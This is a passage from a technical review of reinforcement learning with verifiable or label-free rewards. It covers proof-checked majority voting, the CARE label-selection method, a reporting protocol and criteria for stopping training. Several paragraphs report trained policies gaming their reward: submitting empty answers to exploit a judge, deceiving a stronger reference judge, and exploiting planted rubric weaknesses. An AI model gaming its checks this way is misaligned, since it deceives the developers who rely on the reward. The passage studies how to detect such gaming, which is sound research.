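*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check to the vote. The policy generates eight rollouts, and the system translates the most common answer into Lean and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the rollouts with that answer earn the reward. The table compares average scores on nine benchmarks, including some for programming and general knowledge.

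| Model | Majority vote | Proof-checked vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

The proof-checked vote performed as well as the true answers on average, but not on every benchmark. On AIME 2024, the largest model scored 13.75 with the proof-checked vote and 18.33 with the true answers.

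The system also needs a rule for answers it can't prove, since they may still be right. Chen and colleagues slightly penalise the majority answer and rank the others by popularity. Suppose four rollouts agree on an unproven answer, three agree on another and one gives a third. By the paper's formula, the GRPO advantages are about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42, in that order, so the update mostly promotes the runner-up, which is also unverified.

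One of the paper's comparisons suggests caution about small differences in scores. One variant still rewarded the majority answer when the proof failed. As described, this is the same as plain majority voting, because the majority answer earns 1 whether the proof succeeds or fails. Yet the variant scored 28.26 on the smallest model and 34.16 on the largest, while plain majority voting scored 32.64 and 41.42. Either the description leaves out a difference between the two methods, or separate runs can differ by several points.

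Few decisions in finance, medicine or law reach a conclusion that Lean could prove, so a person would have to do the trusted check. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which labels are worth collecting. They measure a label's value by how much it would change the GRPO advantages. If three of four rollouts give the same answer, those three each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. A label showing that the fourth was right would reverse all four signs, a change of 4 on their measure. A label showing that all four were wrong would set the advantages to zero, a change of 2. A label confirming the majority answer would change nothing.

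The developer can't know this value before buying the label, so the method, CARE, predicts it. A small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using signals such as the spread of answers and the length of the responses. CARE trains on the majority answers rated most likely to be right, giving less weight to those with lower ratings. For the other problems, a second classifier estimates how valuable each label would be. The developer buys the most valuable labels and drops the problems that remain unlabeled.

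The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with labels for 20% of the problems in the middle two rows.

| Labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority votes only | 23.18% | 32.03% | 36.52% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.86% | 32.15% | 35.46% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.67% | 37.07% | 43.59% |
| All | 26.69% | 41.14% | 44.59% |

Training collapsed when the problems to label were chosen at random, but it stayed stable with CARE. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which problems to label, because CARE also dropped doubtful problems, while the random version kept the majority vote for every unlabelled problem. When Wang and colleagues removed those votes and trained only on the randomly chosen problems that had been labelled, the results improved. Even choosing problems with perfect knowledge of how valuable their labels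 would be did worse than CARE when the remaining votes stayed in. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discarding bad labels, which requires no expert time.

A developer with a reasoning filter could use the same idea by sending experts the responses whose verdicts would most change the update, such as a lone pass in a group of failures. The developer would need a separate random sample to estimate the filter's pass rates, because these responses are not chosen at random.

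### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of RLVR. Its main items are these:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its version and settings, and separately those of the grader used for the final evaluation |
| Errors | Both error rates (or J and its uncertainty), measured on responses the policy wrote early in training and again on its final ones; whether the errors are random or follow a pattern; results of deliberate attempts to fool a model-based checker |
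| Training | A trusted reward plotted beside the training reward; the best and final versions of the model; results with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; test questions written after the model's training data ends; results by problem and category |
| Training without labels | The share of rewards that are right, as well as the share of labels |
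| Data | Audited reference answers, and published verdicts and code |

Each item guards against a mistake that researchers have made or could easily make. For example, one study pooled results from three models and found that training without labels had lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%. Average accuracy on the first attempt stayed flat or rose, so the loss was visible only in the results for individual problems. In another experiment, a policy trained against a judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly by learning to submit empty answers, so a researcher who ran it once could have concluded that the judge was safe.

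The protocol requires a trusted reward to plot beside the training reward. In finance, medicine and law, the nearest substitute is expert labels collected at regular intervals. Noisy fields also need further tests.

One way to test a filter is to evaluate the model on several later periods, including market downturns. Sun and colleagues tested Trade-R1 on only four months of rising prices, and running more random seeds would still have covered only those months.

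Another way to test a filter is to try the trained model on data from places that did not supply the training data. Trade-R1 used the US stock market for this. A medical model needs patients from other hospitals, which may record diagnoses differently. A legal model needs cases from other courts that apply the same statutes, which make a fairer test than cases from a country with different law.

The grader for the final evaluation should also have played no part in training. Ye and colleagues used Claude to look for flaws in the reasoning, and sampled eight completions from each step to see how often they reached the right answer. On problems that both models had answered correctly, completions from the PROF model's steps succeeded more often than those from the GRPO model's steps on all five benchmarks. The completion test works only where right answers exist, and a second language model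 can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and then produced outputs that deceived the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard. People therefore still need to grade a sample.

Finally, developers should report results separately for unusual but sound decisions. Suppose one sound decision in ten is unusual, and the filter passes 35% of those and 85% of the others. It then passes 80% of sound decisions overall. But if it also passes 40% of unsound decisions, it favors them over unusual sound ones, and a policy trained on the filter alone would learn to avoid the unusual sound ones. A random sample of 100 sound responses would contain only about ten unusual ones, so experts would have to collect a larger set separately, for example from past decisions that colleagues questioned at the time but later accepted because of the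 reasoning behind them.

### When to stop a run

The clearest reason to stop training is that the reward is rising while expert labels show a falling share of sound responses. He et al. saw this pattern with majority votes. With 100 labels at each check, a fall from 78% sound to 65% would be barely distinguishable from chance, so a developer who waits for certainty will stop late.

A developer can also set a limit on the filter's error rate before training starts. In the worked example, the combined reward becomes worse than outcomes alone once about 76% of unsound responses pass the filter. With 100 labelled unsound responses, a measured pass rate of about 67% has a 95% confidence interval with an upper end of 76%, so 67% would be a sensible point to pause training and label more responses.

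Expert checks alone can be too slow. In the experiment with empty answers, the policies settled on giving them within about 170 steps. Between expert checks, a program can watch for sudden changes in response length, repeated phrases and empty answers, and a second judge can score the same responses as the first. If the two judges' scores diverge, the developer should bring the next expert check forward. Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy as a sign that training is going well. Automated auditors can also help: in the earlier rubric experiments with planted weaknesses, an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited it.

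Reaching a planned number of steps does not show that a run is healthy. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step because of their computing budget, and they leave open whether longer training would have taught the policy to get around the judge.

After stopping training, the developer can return to an earlier saved version of the model, but should test that version on fresh labels. Suppose ten saved versions all produce sound responses 70% of the time, and experts label 100 responses from each. By chance alone, the best-scoring version would appear to produce sound responses about 77% of the time.
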